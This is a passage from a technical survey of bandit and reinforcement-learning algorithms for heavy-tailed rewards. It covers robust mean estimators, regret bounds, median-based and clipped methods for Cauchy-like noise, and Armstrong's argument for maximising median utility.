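The *truncated mean* counts any reward beyond a cut-off B as zero and averages the result. This creates two errors that pull in opposite directions. Discarding everything beyond B shifts the mean by at most u/B^e, which favours a high cut-off. But a high cut-off lets in larger rewards, and the average of what remains then fluctuates more. The two errors balance when B is about

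(un / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+e)),

and substituting this value gives the error rate above, with u in place of v. The cut-off rises as data accumulate, so the estimator does not ignore jackpots for ever. For arm B in the opening example, with e = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, it discards payoffs of 2,000 during the first 11,500 plays or so and counts them from then on. By that time the agent should have seen about a dozen. The weakness of the method is that it measures size from zero. Adding 1,000 to every reward changes nothing about which arm is best, but it pushes u above a million and ruins the guarantee.

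The *median of means* avoids this problem. It splits the rewards into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages. Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024), in *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, trace the method to a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin. It works because, under the moment assumption, each block average has at least a 3/4 probability of lying within a certain distance of the true mean. The median can be further off than that only if at least half the block averages are, and for independent blocks the probability of this falls exponentially with k. About 8 log(1/δ) blocks are enough. With 1,000 rewards and δ = 1/100,000, this means 93 blocks of ten. A single jackpot spoils only one block, and it would take 47 spoiled blocks to move the median far from the true mean. Zhong and colleagues' *mean of medians*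 takes the medians first and then averages them. This difference matters for Cauchy rewards, because their block averages are as spread out as single draws, so longer blocks do not improve the median of means.

Catoni's estimator uses all the rewards at once. The ordinary average is the number m for which the deviations X − m add up to zero. Catoni's estimator first applies a function to each deviation that is nearly linear for small deviations and grows only logarithmically for large ones, then chooses m so that the transformed deviations add up to zero. With 1,000 rewards, variance 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the transformed deviation of a reward 10,000 above m is about 93 times that of a reward 1 above m, rather than 10,000 times. Catoni's guarantee requires finite variance, so it covers only e = 1.

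The table compares Bubeck and colleagues' error bounds, calculated for 1,000 rewards with a mean square of at most 1 and δ = 1/100,000.

| Estimator | Range of e | Needed to compute it, besides δ | Storage | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 0 to 1 | Nothing | A running total | 17 |
| Truncated mean | 0 to 1 | e and u | A running total | 0.43 |
| Median of means | 0 to 1 | Nothing | About log(1/δ) numbers | 1.5 |
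| Catoni's estimator | 1 only | A bound on the variance | Every reward | 0.21 |

The median of means has modest requirements, but its bound is seven times as wide as Catoni's, so the constants matter here. Its rate is still as good as any estimator's. Tamás and colleagues restate a theorem that, for any estimator of the mean, some distribution with the same moment bound produces errors of this order.

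### Robust UCB

Robust UCB, the bandit algorithm that Bubeck and colleagues build on these estimators, plays the arm with the highest value of

robust estimate + v^(1/(1+e)) × (c log t² / n)^(e/(1+e)),

where n is the number of times the agent has played the arm and c depends on the estimator. The reasoning is the same as for ordinary UCB. Suppose an arm's mean is Δ below the best. The agent keeps choosing it only until its bonus has shrunk to about half of Δ, unless one of the estimates fails, which is rare by design. That takes on the order of log T / Δ^((1+e)/e) plays over T rounds, and each costs Δ, so the regret from this arm is of order

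(v/Δ)^(1/e) × log T.

At e = 1 this is proportional to (log T)/Δ, the same order as for rewards between 0 and 1. So if rewards are unbounded but have finite variance, an agent that uses the right estimator loses only a constant factor compared with the bounded case. This is the best evidence for the view that the problem was using the sample average to estimate the mean, rather than having the mean as the goal.

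Below e = 1 the regret still grows only logarithmically with T, but the gap Δ now enters through the factor (1/Δ)^(1/e). For a gap of 0.1, this factor is 10 at e = 1, 100 at e = 0.5 and ten billion at e = 0.1. The guarantee at e = 0.1 is therefore useless to an agent with a million rounds to play.

### The limits of any estimator

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a cleverer algorithm would not avoid this, using a pair of arms that pay only rare jackpots. In one version for e = 0.5, the better arm pays 100 with probability 1 in 1,000, the worse arm pays 100 with probability 1 in 2,000, and both otherwise pay nothing. Their means are 0.1 and 0.05, and E|X|^1.5 is 1 for the better arm and ½ for the worse. The agent can tell them apart only by counting jackpots. The better arm has a 37% chance of paying none in 1,000 plays, so the agent needs several thousand plays of each. Halving the gap between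 the means makes the jackpot in this construction four times as big and eight times as rare. At e = 0.1, it makes the jackpot 1,024 times as big and 2,048 times as rare.

The worst case for an agent with K arms and T rounds is a gap just too small to detect with T/K plays of each arm. That gap is about (K/T)^(e/(1+e)). Since the agent cannot find the best arm, it loses this amount in a large share of the T rounds, which makes the regret at least of order

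K^(e/(1+e)) × T^(1/(1+e)).

Robust UCB achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* that Robust UCB cannot avoid this factor. They removed the dependence on log T with a different algorithm, which adds random noise to its estimates instead of a bonus.

Ignoring constants and the number of arms, the regret bound for T = 1,000,000 rounds is about 1,000 at e = 1, 285,000 at e = 0.1 and 872,000 at e = 0.01. At e = 0 the bound is T, which guarantees nothing, because an agent that never learns also has regret proportional to T. The bound rises gradually to T as e falls to 0, so over a million rounds the guarantee is nearly as weak when the mean barely exists as when there is no mean.

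Capping the rewards does not solve this problem. If a designer discards all Cauchy rewards larger than a billion in size, the remaining rewards have finite variance and formally qualify for e = 1. But their standard deviation is about 25,000, and the worst-case regret scales with it, so the guarantee only bounds regret over a million rounds at order 25 million. An agent that always played an arm centred 1 below the best would lose only 1 million over the same period.

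### States, actions and features

Zhuang and Sui's *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* applies the same idea to full reinforcement learning. It builds on UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for every transition probability and every mean reward. UCRL2 finds the most favourable decision process consistent with those intervals and follows the best policy for it until there is enough new data to recompute. Heavy-UCRL2 changes only the reward intervals, which it centres on a robust estimate and widens to the rate above. Using the sample average with valid intervals does not work, because those intervals grow like a power of t and the agent ends up exploring at random.

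With S states and A actions, the regret of Heavy-UCRL2 is at most of order

D S √(AT) + (SAT)^(1/(1+e)),

up to logarithms. D is the diameter, the expected time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. The first term comes from learning the transitions. With bounded rewards it dominates, and theorists often treat the rewards as known for that reason. With e below 1 the second term eventually overtakes it, so learning what the actions pay becomes harder than learning where they lead. Zhuang and Sui proved that this is unavoidable by placing the jackpot arms inside a two-state process, which gives a lower bound of order (SA)^(e/(1+e)) × T^(1/(1+e)).

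For tasks that run in episodes of fixed length, their Heavy-Q-Learning matches that bound in S, A and T, up to logarithmic factors. It is Q-learning with an exploration bonus, except that the update treats a reward as zero if it exceeds a cut-off that rises with the number of visits. The median of means would not suit Q-learning, because the agent would have to reprocess its whole history at each step. Heavy-Q-Learning also needs an upper bound on the mean rewards to set its optimistic initial values.

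Zhuang and Sui tested both algorithms on two small decision processes, with noise of tail index 1.1 and e set to 0.05. At that e, the worst-case guarantee for a million rounds is about 518,000 before constants, which is very weak. Averaged over 30 runs, though, both algorithms did clearly better than plain Q-learning and a Bayesian method that assumes normal rewards. The standard methods earned more at first, then settled on poor policies and never found the best one. In a third test, they added similar noise to MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A deep Q-network with the rising cut-off learned a near-optimal policy, while versions with a fixed cut-off or no cut-off got stuck. But all this noise was symmetric, so each mean was also a median. The experiments therefore show that limiting extreme rewards helps, but not that the mean was the right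 goal.

Later work has mostly improved how the guarantees depend on the size of the problem. In a *linear bandit*, each option has d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For some years researchers took d × T^(1/(1+e)) to be the best possible rate. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, pointed out that the lower bound behind this belief used rewards whose moments grew with d. With the moments held fixed, they proved a lower bound of order d^(2e/(1+e)) × T^(1/(1+e)) and gave an algorithm with d^((1+3e)/(2(1+e))) in place of d. With 100 features and e = 0.5, the algorithm reduces the old factor of 100 to about 46, while the factor in the lower bound is about 22. The two factors are equal at e = 1. For linear contextual bandits in general, where the available options change from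 round to round, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) still gives the older rate as the one to match. None of these results improves the factor T^(1/(1+e)).

Earlier algorithms for heavy-tailed decision processes assumed that the reward distributions stay fixed, and most guaranteed only the worst-case rate even then. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that handles both fixed and changing distributions without requiring advance knowledge of which it will face. It works with losses instead of rewards, and its regret is of order log T if the loss distributions are fixed and of order T^(1/(1+e)) if an adversary may change them in every episode. The algorithm ignores any loss above a cut-off and subtracts a correction for what it ignored. The cut-off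 is lower for situations the current policy rarely reaches, because the algorithm divides each loss by the probability of reaching it, which would magnify a large loss in a rare situation.

When the agent must also learn the transitions, the result has an additional condition that, for every M, the expected loss must not be negative after removing all losses with absolute value above M. The regret in a stable environment is then of order (log T)². Chen and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for heavy-tailed processes with unknown transitions.

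### What the agent must know in advance

Most of these algorithms take e and a moment bound as inputs. The median of means can be computed without them, but Robust UCB needs them to set its bonus. If the designer sets the bound too low or e too high, the bonus is too small and the agent may drop the best arm too early. If the bound is too high or e too low, the agent wastes rounds on exploration.

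Data alone cannot establish a bound on E|X|^(1+e). Adding a one-in-a-billion chance of a reward of 10^12 would raise this moment by at least 1,000, yet a sample of a million rewards would have a 99.9% chance of not including that reward. Zhuang and Sui suspected that no algorithm could avoid this problem without further assumptions. Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for bandits in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, proving that an algorithm that isn't given both e and the bound cannot match the worst-case regret of one that is.

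In *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, Genalti and Metelli (2026) then calculated how much worse an agent does when it doesn't know u. An arm that has given low rewards so far may be poor, or it may be excellent but produce its large rewards only rarely. An agent that knows u can work out how long to keep trying such an arm. One that doesn't must choose between exploring a lot, which wastes pulls on easy problems, and exploring little, which risks missing the best arm on hard ones. If its regret must grow at the same rate on both, the slowest rate it can achieve is T^((1+e)/(1+2e)).

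Their algorithm plays the arms in rotation for a fixed number of rounds, compares the arms' medians of means and commits to the arm with the highest one. With two arms and a million rounds, the version that needs neither e nor u explores for about 13,000 rounds. The table gives the worst-case regret over a million rounds, again without constants.

| e | e and u known | Only e known | Neither known |
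|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.1 | 285,000 | 316,000 | 433,000 |
| 0.01 | 872,000 | 873,000 | 913,000 |

Lacking this knowledge increases regret most, in relative terms, where the tails are lightest. At e = 1 it multiplies the regret by ten, while at e = 0.01 it adds little because the regret is already close to its maximum. The last column uses an exploration time tuned for e = 1, and a different tuning would improve some rows and worsen others. Genalti and Metelli also proved that no algorithm without this knowledge can keep its regret below a fixed fraction of T, relative to the scale of the rewards, for all values of e at once.

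Lee and colleagues extended an influence function like Catoni's to rewards with infinite variance, and obtained an estimator that needs e but not u. According to Genalti and colleagues, the regret bound of the resulting algorithm still contains a factor that grows exponentially with u.

The alternative is to make a different assumption about the rewards. Genalti and colleagues assume that, for every M, the best arm's rewards larger than M in absolute value have an expectation of zero or less. Under this condition, they nearly match the guarantees available when e and u are known, without knowing either. Their algorithm chooses its cut-off from the data and sets the width of its bonus from the observed variance. The condition rules out a best arm that owes its advantage to rare, very large rewards. But at M = 0 it also requires the best arm's mean to be zero or negative, which suits problems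 framed as losses and excludes any arm with a positive mean.

Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, looked for the weakest sufficient condition. Suppose a rare event has probability p. After about 1/p plays the agent has probably not seen it, and the data look like draws from the rest of the distribution. Do and Nguyen call the tail "visible" if the part of the mean that comes from the event is at most a fixed multiple of the standard error of such data. A bonus based on the observed spread then also covers what the agent has not yet seen. Only the best arm has to satisfy this condition, and only for rare high rewards. The jackpot arms fail it because every reward except the jackpot is zero, so data without a jackpot have no spread. Symmetric rewards with a mean satisfy it. One version of the condition also admits Pareto rewards, as long as their tail index is bounded away from 1, and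 includes every distribution that Genalti and colleagues' condition allows.

For variance-based guarantees, Do and Nguyen showed that visibility is necessary as well as sufficient, up to constants. But their algorithm needs the multiple and the range of probabilities it covers as inputs, and they proved that no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret on every visible problem without such inputs. The designer therefore still needs prior knowledge, though it may be easier to judge than the knowledge it replaces.

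Given those inputs, the algorithm achieves regret of order log T even when the rewards have a mean but no higher moment, the case e = 0. This is consistent with the empty guarantee there, because that guarantee concerns the worst problem for each T, while this result fixes one problem and lets T grow. The coefficient of log T can be very large. For one family of rewards, with tails like 1/(t (log t)²), Do and Nguyen proved that it grows like exp(A/Δ)/Δ as the gap Δ between two arms shrinks, where A is a constant, and that no algorithm that learns reliably across the family can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If A is 1, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the regret by about 44,000 and the number of plays needed to separate the arms by about 88,000.

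## Treating extreme rewards as noise around a centre

Better estimates of the mean are no use to an agent whose arms have no mean. It needs another goal, and the simplest candidate is the centre of each arm's distribution. Zhong and colleagues start from a model in which each arm has a fixed, unknown centre μ and pays

X = μ + η,

where η is random noise. The noise must be symmetric, so that +10 is as likely as −10, and P(|η| > y) must be at most 1/y^a for some positive a. Nothing requires it to have a mean. Standard Cauchy noise qualifies with a = 1, and the model also admits a = 0.1, a far heavier tail.

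The best arm is now the one with the highest centre, and pseudo-regret replaces ordinary regret as the measure of success. If every arm has a mean, expected pseudo-regret equals ordinary regret. Pseudo-regret is still finite when the arms have no means, because it adds up the gaps between centres and excludes the noise.

For the same reason, pseudo-regret is a poor measure of the rewards an agent collects. Suppose one agent always plays a Cauchy arm with centre 1 and another always plays one with centre 0, both with scale 1. After T rounds their pseudo-regrets are 0 and T, the largest possible gap. But their total rewards are Cauchy with centres T and 0, both with scale T, so the first agent has the lower total 35% of the time for every T. If the rewards had means, that probability would fall to zero as T grew. Pseudo-regret therefore suits a designer who cares about the centres and regards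 the rest of the reward as noise.

### The mean of medians

Zhong and colleagues estimate a centre by averaging the medians of blocks of rewards. The medians have thinner tails than the rewards. The median of three Cauchy draws exceeds a large t only if at least two of the draws do. One draw exceeds t with probability about 1/(πt), so at least two of three do with probability about 3/(πt)². The tail index rises from 1 to 2, which is enough for a mean to exist. The median of five draws has tail index 3 and a variance of 1.22. *Breaking the Heavy-Tailed Noise Barrier in Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Puchkin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that if noise is symmetric and its density falls at least as fast as 1/|u|^(a+1), the median of 2m + 1 draws has mean zero and finite variance whenever m is above 3/a. For Cauchy noise, the smallest number of draws this rule covers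 is nine, although five are enough for finite variance.

Zhong and colleagues bound the block median directly. In a block of m rewards, it lies within 4^(1/a) of the centre with probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−m/8).

Under the tail assumption, each reward has at most a 1/4 chance of lying further than 4^(1/a) from the centre. The median can lie above that range only if at least half the rewards do, and by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most exp(−m/8). The same bound applies to the median lying below the range. The distance 4^(1/a) is 4 for a = 1, 16 for a = 0.5 and about a million for a = 0.1.

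This distance does not shrink as the block grows, so the proof relies on averaging many block medians for accuracy. This step requires symmetry, which makes the errors of the block medians cancel on average. With n rewards in blocks of about √n, the proven error is of order 4^(1/a)/n^(1/4), up to logarithms. For Cauchy rewards the true error is much smaller, close to the plain median's error of π/(2√n) over all n rewards. The two-stage construction mainly makes the proof easier.

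### Passing the medians to an ordinary algorithm

Zhong and colleagues can then reuse any bandit algorithm designed for light-tailed rewards. When the algorithm picks an arm, the agent plays it N times in a row and gives the algorithm the mean of medians of those rewards as if it were a single reward. If N is large enough, every number the algorithm receives is within 1 of the true centre with high probability.

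Over T rounds the algorithm makes T/N decisions. If its regret grows like the square root of the number of decisions, the total pseudo-regret is of order

N × √(T/N) = √(NT).

N needs to grow only like (log T)², so even for Cauchy rewards this bound is close to √T, the rate for rewards with finite variance. The lower bounds for heavy-tailed bandits do not rule this out, because they rely on jackpot arms, whose rewards are asymmetric. For linear bandits with d features, the bound is of order d√(NT), up to logarithms. The designer needs only a lower bound on a, but must first scale the noise to fit the tail condition, which takes some knowledge of its spread.

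The constants are a serious problem. With block medians over √N rewards and failure probability δ, N must be at least

(16 log(2T/δ))².

For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, N is about 53,900 plays, so the agent would run out of rounds before collecting its first filtered reward. Even with δ close to 1, N is about 25,000. At a million rounds, N is about 93,500, so the agent makes ten decisions, too few to try each of 20 arms once. At a hundred million rounds, it makes about 690. N must also be at least (2 × 4^(2/a) × log(4/δ))², which for δ = 0.01 is 36,800 when a = 1 and 9.4 million when a = 0.5.

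Cauchy rewards need far less data than this. The theorem requires each filtered reward to be within 1 of the centre with probability 1 − δ/T, here 0.999999. A standard Cauchy draw exceeds 1 with probability exactly 1/4, and a sharper version of the same counting argument shows that the plain median of 101 draws is accurate enough. The theorem uses the other 53,800 plays because its inequalities are loose and it covers every distribution that satisfies the tail condition.

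Zhong and colleagues compared two versions of their method with six earlier algorithms for heavy-tailed linear bandits, using 20 arms with ten features each and averaging ten runs of 10,000 rounds. The noise followed Student's t distribution, which is symmetric. Its number of degrees of freedom is the tail index, and one degree of freedom gives the Cauchy distribution. With 3 degrees of freedom, the new method and the earlier algorithms all performed well. With 1.02, where a mean still exists, the new method did well and all six earlier algorithms did poorly. The new method also had much lower pseudo-regret with 1 and 0.5 degrees of freedom. None of the earlier algorithms has valid settings in those two cases, so Zhong and colleagues gave them e = 0.01 and tuned their moment bounds for good performance.

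In a further test with 1.02 degrees of freedom, Zhong and colleagues added the mean of medians as a filter before each of the six earlier algorithms. The estimation errors then approached zero steadily, which is good evidence that the filter caused the improvement. But the experiments do not test the theorem's block length. Zhong and colleagues write that they set it according to the theorem, but that is impossible within 10,000 plays, so they must have used shorter blocks or counted each block as one round.

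The method also requires an option to remain available for N plays in a row, so it does not suit problems where the options change every round.

### Clipping each step

Dorn and colleagues avoid long blocks by adjusting the estimate after every reward or every few rewards. Their algorithm, Clipped-SGD-UCB, treats estimation as an optimisation problem and solves it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes many small, noisy steps towards a minimum. For each arm it stores an estimate x and, in the simplest version, updates it by

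x ← x + γ × clip(X − x),

where γ is a step size and "clip" replaces anything beyond ±λ with ±λ. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 10, a reward of 50,000 moves an estimate of 0 up by 0.1. Without clipping, it would move it by 500. If x is above the centre of a symmetric distribution, the clipped steps pull it down on average, and if x is below, they pull it up. The agent then adds a bonus and chooses an arm as in ordinary UCB.

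With K arms, the worst-case pseudo-regret is of order

log T × √(KT log T).

The version published in 2025 (Dorn and colleagues) gives the same rate. For an arm whose centre is Δ below that of the best arm, the bound is of order (log T)³/Δ, compared with (log T)/Δ for Robust UCB when rewards have finite variance.

The constants are large here too. The proof contains a factor of 5,400 times the variance of the noise in each step. With ten arms centred at 0, 1, …, 9, a variance of 1 and starting estimates within 10 of the centres, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 11 million. An agent that always played the worst arm would have a pseudo-regret of only 90,000 over the same period. The bound stays above that agent's pseudo-regret until about 1.5 billion rounds.

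In simulations, the algorithm does much better than its bound. Dorn and colleagues ran 100 trials on these ten arms with standard Cauchy noise and a budget of 10,000 plays. They counted the trials in which the average pseudo-regret per round never fell to a target, and recorded the running time by which 90% of trials had finished.

| Algorithm | Rewards per step | Missed target of 0.1 | Missed target of 0.05 | Time to reach 0.1 |
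|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped SGD, single reward | 1 | 7 | 17 | 2.8 s |
| Clipped SGD, median of three | 3 | 17 | 18 | 2.4 s |
| Clipped SGD, median of three averages of two | 6 | 12 | 30 | 1.3 s |
| Robust UCB with median of means | 1 | 37 | 37 | 32.9 s |

Robust UCB missed both targets in the same number of trials, which suggests that the agent was stuck on a wrong arm rather than learning slowly. Unlucky early rewards may explain this. After three plays, the median of means has only one block, so it is a plain average, which falls more than 1 below the centre 25% of the time. Dorn and colleagues started their own estimates from the median of three rewards, which falls that low 16% of the time.

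Robust UCB learned slightly faster per round than the clipped algorithms when there were 100 arms only 0.02 apart, but each of its rounds took far more computing time. Dorn and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best convergence, which an agent facing an unknown problem could not do.

The proof assumes that the noise in each step has finite variance before clipping, and none of the three tested versions meets this assumption. With Cauchy rewards, a single reward has no mean, and the median of three has a mean but infinite variance. Averaging two rewards first does not change the tail index. The version with the weakest theoretical support missed the targets least often, so clipping is probably the main reason the method works in practice.

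In *Median Clipping for Zeroth-order Non-Smooth Convex Optimization and Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Kornilov, Dorn and colleagues (2024) combine medians and clipping in a randomised algorithm. The algorithm keeps a probability for each arm, takes the median of a small batch of observations, clips it and uses the result to adjust the probabilities. For Cauchy noise, a batch has seven observations. They prove regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, for symmetric noise with any positive tail index.

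They tested their algorithm on two arms with centres half a unit apart and Cauchy noise of scale 3, over 100 runs of 30,000 plays each. It learned to pick the better arm, but two algorithms designed for heavy-tailed rewards that have a mean, including the one by Lee and colleagues, did not.

### Median of means on Cauchy rewards

Robust UCB still succeeded in 63 of those 100 trials, although its guarantee requires a mean. The median of means can still find the centre of a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. Zhong and colleagues describe the estimator as no longer valid without a mean, which is true of its guarantee.

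Since averaging does not narrow the spread of Cauchy rewards, the median of k block averages behaves like the median of k single rewards, with a standard deviation of about π/(2√k). If the agent keeps blocks of ten and adds more of them as data arrive, the error falls like 1/√n, though the agent needs ten times as much data as it would with the plain median to reach the same accuracy. Making the blocks longer without increasing their number does not reduce the error.

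The table gives the error that each estimator exceeds half the time, for standard Cauchy rewards.

| Estimator | 1,000 rewards | 100,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0.034 | 0.0034 |
| Mean of medians, blocks of five | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Median of means, blocks of ten | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Median of means, 93 blocks | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Robust UCB behaves much like the case in the last row. Bubeck and colleagues' rule allows at most 148 blocks at round 10,000, and never more than half the number of plays. An arm's estimate improves normally for about its first 300 plays and then almost stops improving, because further plays only lengthen the blocks. The number of blocks grows with log t, so the error tends to zero, but it would take until about round 10^16 to halve from its level at round 10,000.

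This is accurate enough for arms whose centres are 1 apart. For centres 0.1 apart, the estimates at round 10,000 rank the two arms wrongly about 29% of the time, even if the agent has played each arm 5,000 times. The plain medians of the same rewards would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Longer blocks give more accurate averages when rewards have a mean, but not when they are Cauchy, so a rule suited to rewards with a mean wastes most of the data on Cauchy rewards.

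### What symmetry contributes

Assuming that the noise η is symmetric about zero simplifies the proofs and also fixes the value of μ. The equation X = μ + η alone doesn't determine μ, because one can add 5 to μ, subtract 5 from every value of η and get the same rewards. Requiring the noise to have mean zero would determine μ, but this is impossible when the noise has no mean. Some other rule is then needed, and symmetry about zero is the least controversial one. Zhong and colleagues therefore call symmetry necessary for the problem to be well-defined.

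Suppose an arm is equally likely to give a gain or a loss, with sizes drawn from a Cauchy distribution and gains then multiplied by three. The median reward is 0, but the average of N rewards drifts upwards like (2/π) log N, so the median of means rises by roughly 3 as the blocks grow from ten rewards to a thousand. The clipped update settles near 0 if λ is small and higher if λ is large. These methods all estimate the same number when the noise is symmetric, but here they give different answers, which can depend on a setting that the designer chose for technical reasons.

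Zhong and colleagues add that if a is above 1, one can assume that the noise has mean zero instead of assuming that it is symmetric. That makes the problem well-defined, but their estimator then converges to the wrong number. For exponentially distributed rewards with mean 1, the mean of medians approaches 0.83 with blocks of three and about 0.69 with very long blocks. The method would also rank a certain reward of 1 above the jackpot arm that pays 2,000 once in 1,000 plays on average.

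Puchkin and colleagues relax the symmetry assumption, which they call "rather restrictive", by splitting the noise density into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric remainder. The symmetric part may be as heavy-tailed as the Cauchy, but the remainder must contribute nothing to the mean and have a finite second moment. Averaging a block of rewards then makes the distribution nearly symmetric, because the remainder's influence fades while the Cauchy part keeps its shape. They add a little normal noise for technical reasons and take the median of several of these averages. The method handles asymmetry in the middle of the distribution, but not an arm whose gains have a heavier tail than its losses.

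For example, suppose noise is standard Cauchy 70% of the time and otherwise exponential with mean 1, shifted down by 1 to have mean 0. Puchkin and colleagues' condition holds with centre 0, but the median is −0.12. If arm A has this noise around a centre of 0.1, and arm B has pure Cauchy noise around 0, then A has a higher centre than B but a lower median.

Dorn and colleagues tested their algorithms with this mixture, with a similar one that contains Pareto noise, and with one-sided Fréchet noise of tail index 1, which has an infinite mean. Their proof covers none of these three cases. In a separate test with Fréchet noise of tail index 1.25, which has a finite mean, Robust UCB did better on ten arms spaced 1 apart, and the clipped algorithms did better when the spacing was 0.1.

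These experiments barely test the danger of asymmetry, because every arm had noise of the same shape. An estimator that is off by 0.12 on every arm still ranks the arms correctly. Comparing such arms doesn't require symmetric noise. If an agent subtracts one arm's reward from another's, the difference is distributed symmetrically around the gap between their μ values, whatever shape their noise shares. The arm with the higher μ also has a higher chance of beating every threshold, so it is clearly better. A harder test would give the arms noise of different shapes, as in the example of A and B above.

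Small departures from symmetry need not make the centre much harder to estimate. In *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions*, Novikov, Steurer and Tiegel (2023) studied samples in which an adversary replaces a small share of the data. For a broad class of symmetric distributions, including products of Cauchy distributions, they estimate the centre about as accurately as if the data were normal. In one dimension, an adversary who replaces 1% of a large standard Cauchy sample can move its median by only about 0.03, however extreme the replacements. The distribution must have some probability near its centre. If an arm's rewards are always at least 10 away from the centre, half of them above and half below, the sample median keeps jumping from one side to the other.

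Most later work on heavy-tailed bandits still assumes a finite mean. Park, Cho and Lee, in *Boltzmann Exploration for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, and Tajdini and colleagues all require a finite moment of some order above 1. Work on stochastic optimisation has made more progress without assuming a finite mean. *Sharp High-Probability Rates for Nonlinear SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise via Symmetrization* proves that clipped and similar methods converge under symmetric noise without any moment condition, and proposes new estimators for asymmetric noise.

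Kornilov and colleagues accept that symmetry is a limitation but argue that it matters less than it seems. They suggest running several algorithms, each suited to different conditions, and keeping whichever performs best, as some industrial optimisation software does. This works when there is an agreed way to measure performance. An agent whose rewards have no mean cannot compare the algorithms by their average rewards, for the same reason it cannot compare the arms that way. If it uses medians or clipped averages instead, it has already chosen what to count as the centre.

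## Choosing by the median or another measure of the typical result

The median gives the centre of a symmetric reward distribution. An agent can also adopt the median as its goal and choose the action with the highest median result. This rule applies to asymmetric distributions too, because every distribution has a median.

Stuart Armstrong (2015) argued for maximising median utility in *Median utility rather than mean?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A median maximiser can compare Cauchy gambles, and it needs only a ranking of the outcomes. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it gives paying a positive expected utility. A median maximiser refuses, because the median result of paying is the loss of the money.

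Armstrong also argued that the median agrees with the mean in ordinary life. The two never differ by more than the outcomes' average distance from the mean, and when many independent results add up, that distance usually grows more slowly than the total. Suppose a bet costs 5p and gives a 10% chance of £1. A median maximiser refuses a single bet, because its median result is a loss of 5p. If it is offered seven, it takes them all, because the chance of winning at least once is 52%. If it is offered a hundred and must decide in advance how many to take, it takes 97. A mean maximiser takes all hundred, which raises the expected profit by only 15p.

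### Choosing a whole policy at once

An agent that refuses a single bet but accepts seven such bets together cannot be judging each bet separately. Armstrong therefore has the agent list every possible policy, calculate the median overall result of each, and commit to the one with the highest median.

This partly answers the earlier argument for keeping the mean, in which arm A always pays 1 and arm B pays 2,000 once in 1,000 plays on average. The median of a single reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, which favours A. But over 693 or more rounds, always playing B has a higher median total than always playing A, because B is then more likely than not to pay 2,000 at least once.

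If the rewards have no finite mean, the median result per game may not converge as the number of games grows. For symmetric Cauchy arms it stays constant. The total of n rewards centred on c has median nc, so the ranking of the arms is the same for every n. But in the St Petersburg game, typical winnings per game keep rising with the number of games, so the price a median maximiser would pay per game depends on how many it expects to play. Armstrong accepts this kind of dependence, and even wants the agent to pay Pascal's muggers if it meets enough of them.

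### Disasters in the worse half

Suppose a button kills the agent with probability 49% and otherwise pays $5. A median maximiser that will never face another choice presses it. Armstrong concedes that maximising the median works badly for isolated choices, but replies that real agents face many risks and should consider them together.

Armstrong's main example is the seatbelt. Suppose each car journey without one carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and a median maximiser will make 5,000 journeys. If it considers only these, it never wears a seatbelt, because its total chance of death is 39%, which is below 50%. Now add other risks of the same size, such as crossing the road without looking, until there are 20,000. Ignoring them all would mean an 86% chance of death, so the agent takes about 13,070 precautions, just enough to bring that chance below 50%. A mean maximiser takes all 20,000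 if the inconvenience of each is negligible. Armstrong points out that the two agents take many of the same precautions, but admits that their outcomes are still very different.

A commenter, AlexMennen, objected that adding lesser harms such as injuries does not solve the problem, because the agent is indifferent to what happens within the worse half of its outcomes. For example, if losing its house puts the agent in the worse half anyway, an insurance payout cannot raise the median, but the premium lowers it.

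AlexMennen granted that uncertainty about the rest of life makes the median more sensitive to risk. Suppose the quality of the agent's life, if it survives, is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A 49% chance of death then lowers the median by 2.06, to about the 2nd percentile of surviving lives, so the agent would give up a lot to avoid it. A 1% chance of death lowers the median by only 0.013, whether death is 10 units worse than an average life or a million. A mean maximiser would give up 0.1 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. A median maximiser therefore weighs a small risk by the spread of unrelated outcomes and not by how bad the disaster is, which seems a more serious fault than the one in the button example.

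### Independence

Choosing by the median also violates *independence*, one of the axioms behind expected utility. This axiom requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. A 60% chance of 2, otherwise 0, has median 2, so it ranks above a sure 1. If each is mixed with a 45% chance of 0, the order reverses, because the gamble becomes a 33% chance of 2, with median 0, and the sure 1 becomes a 55% chance of 1, with median 1.

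An agent with such preferences can lose money by changing its mind. Before it knows whether the 45% event has happened, it plans to take the sure 1. Once it learns that the event didn't happen, it prefers the gamble and would pay to switch. Armstrong answers that an agent that chooses a policy once and keeps to it never makes that payment. But that agent must take the sure 1 even when it would prefer the gamble if it chose again.

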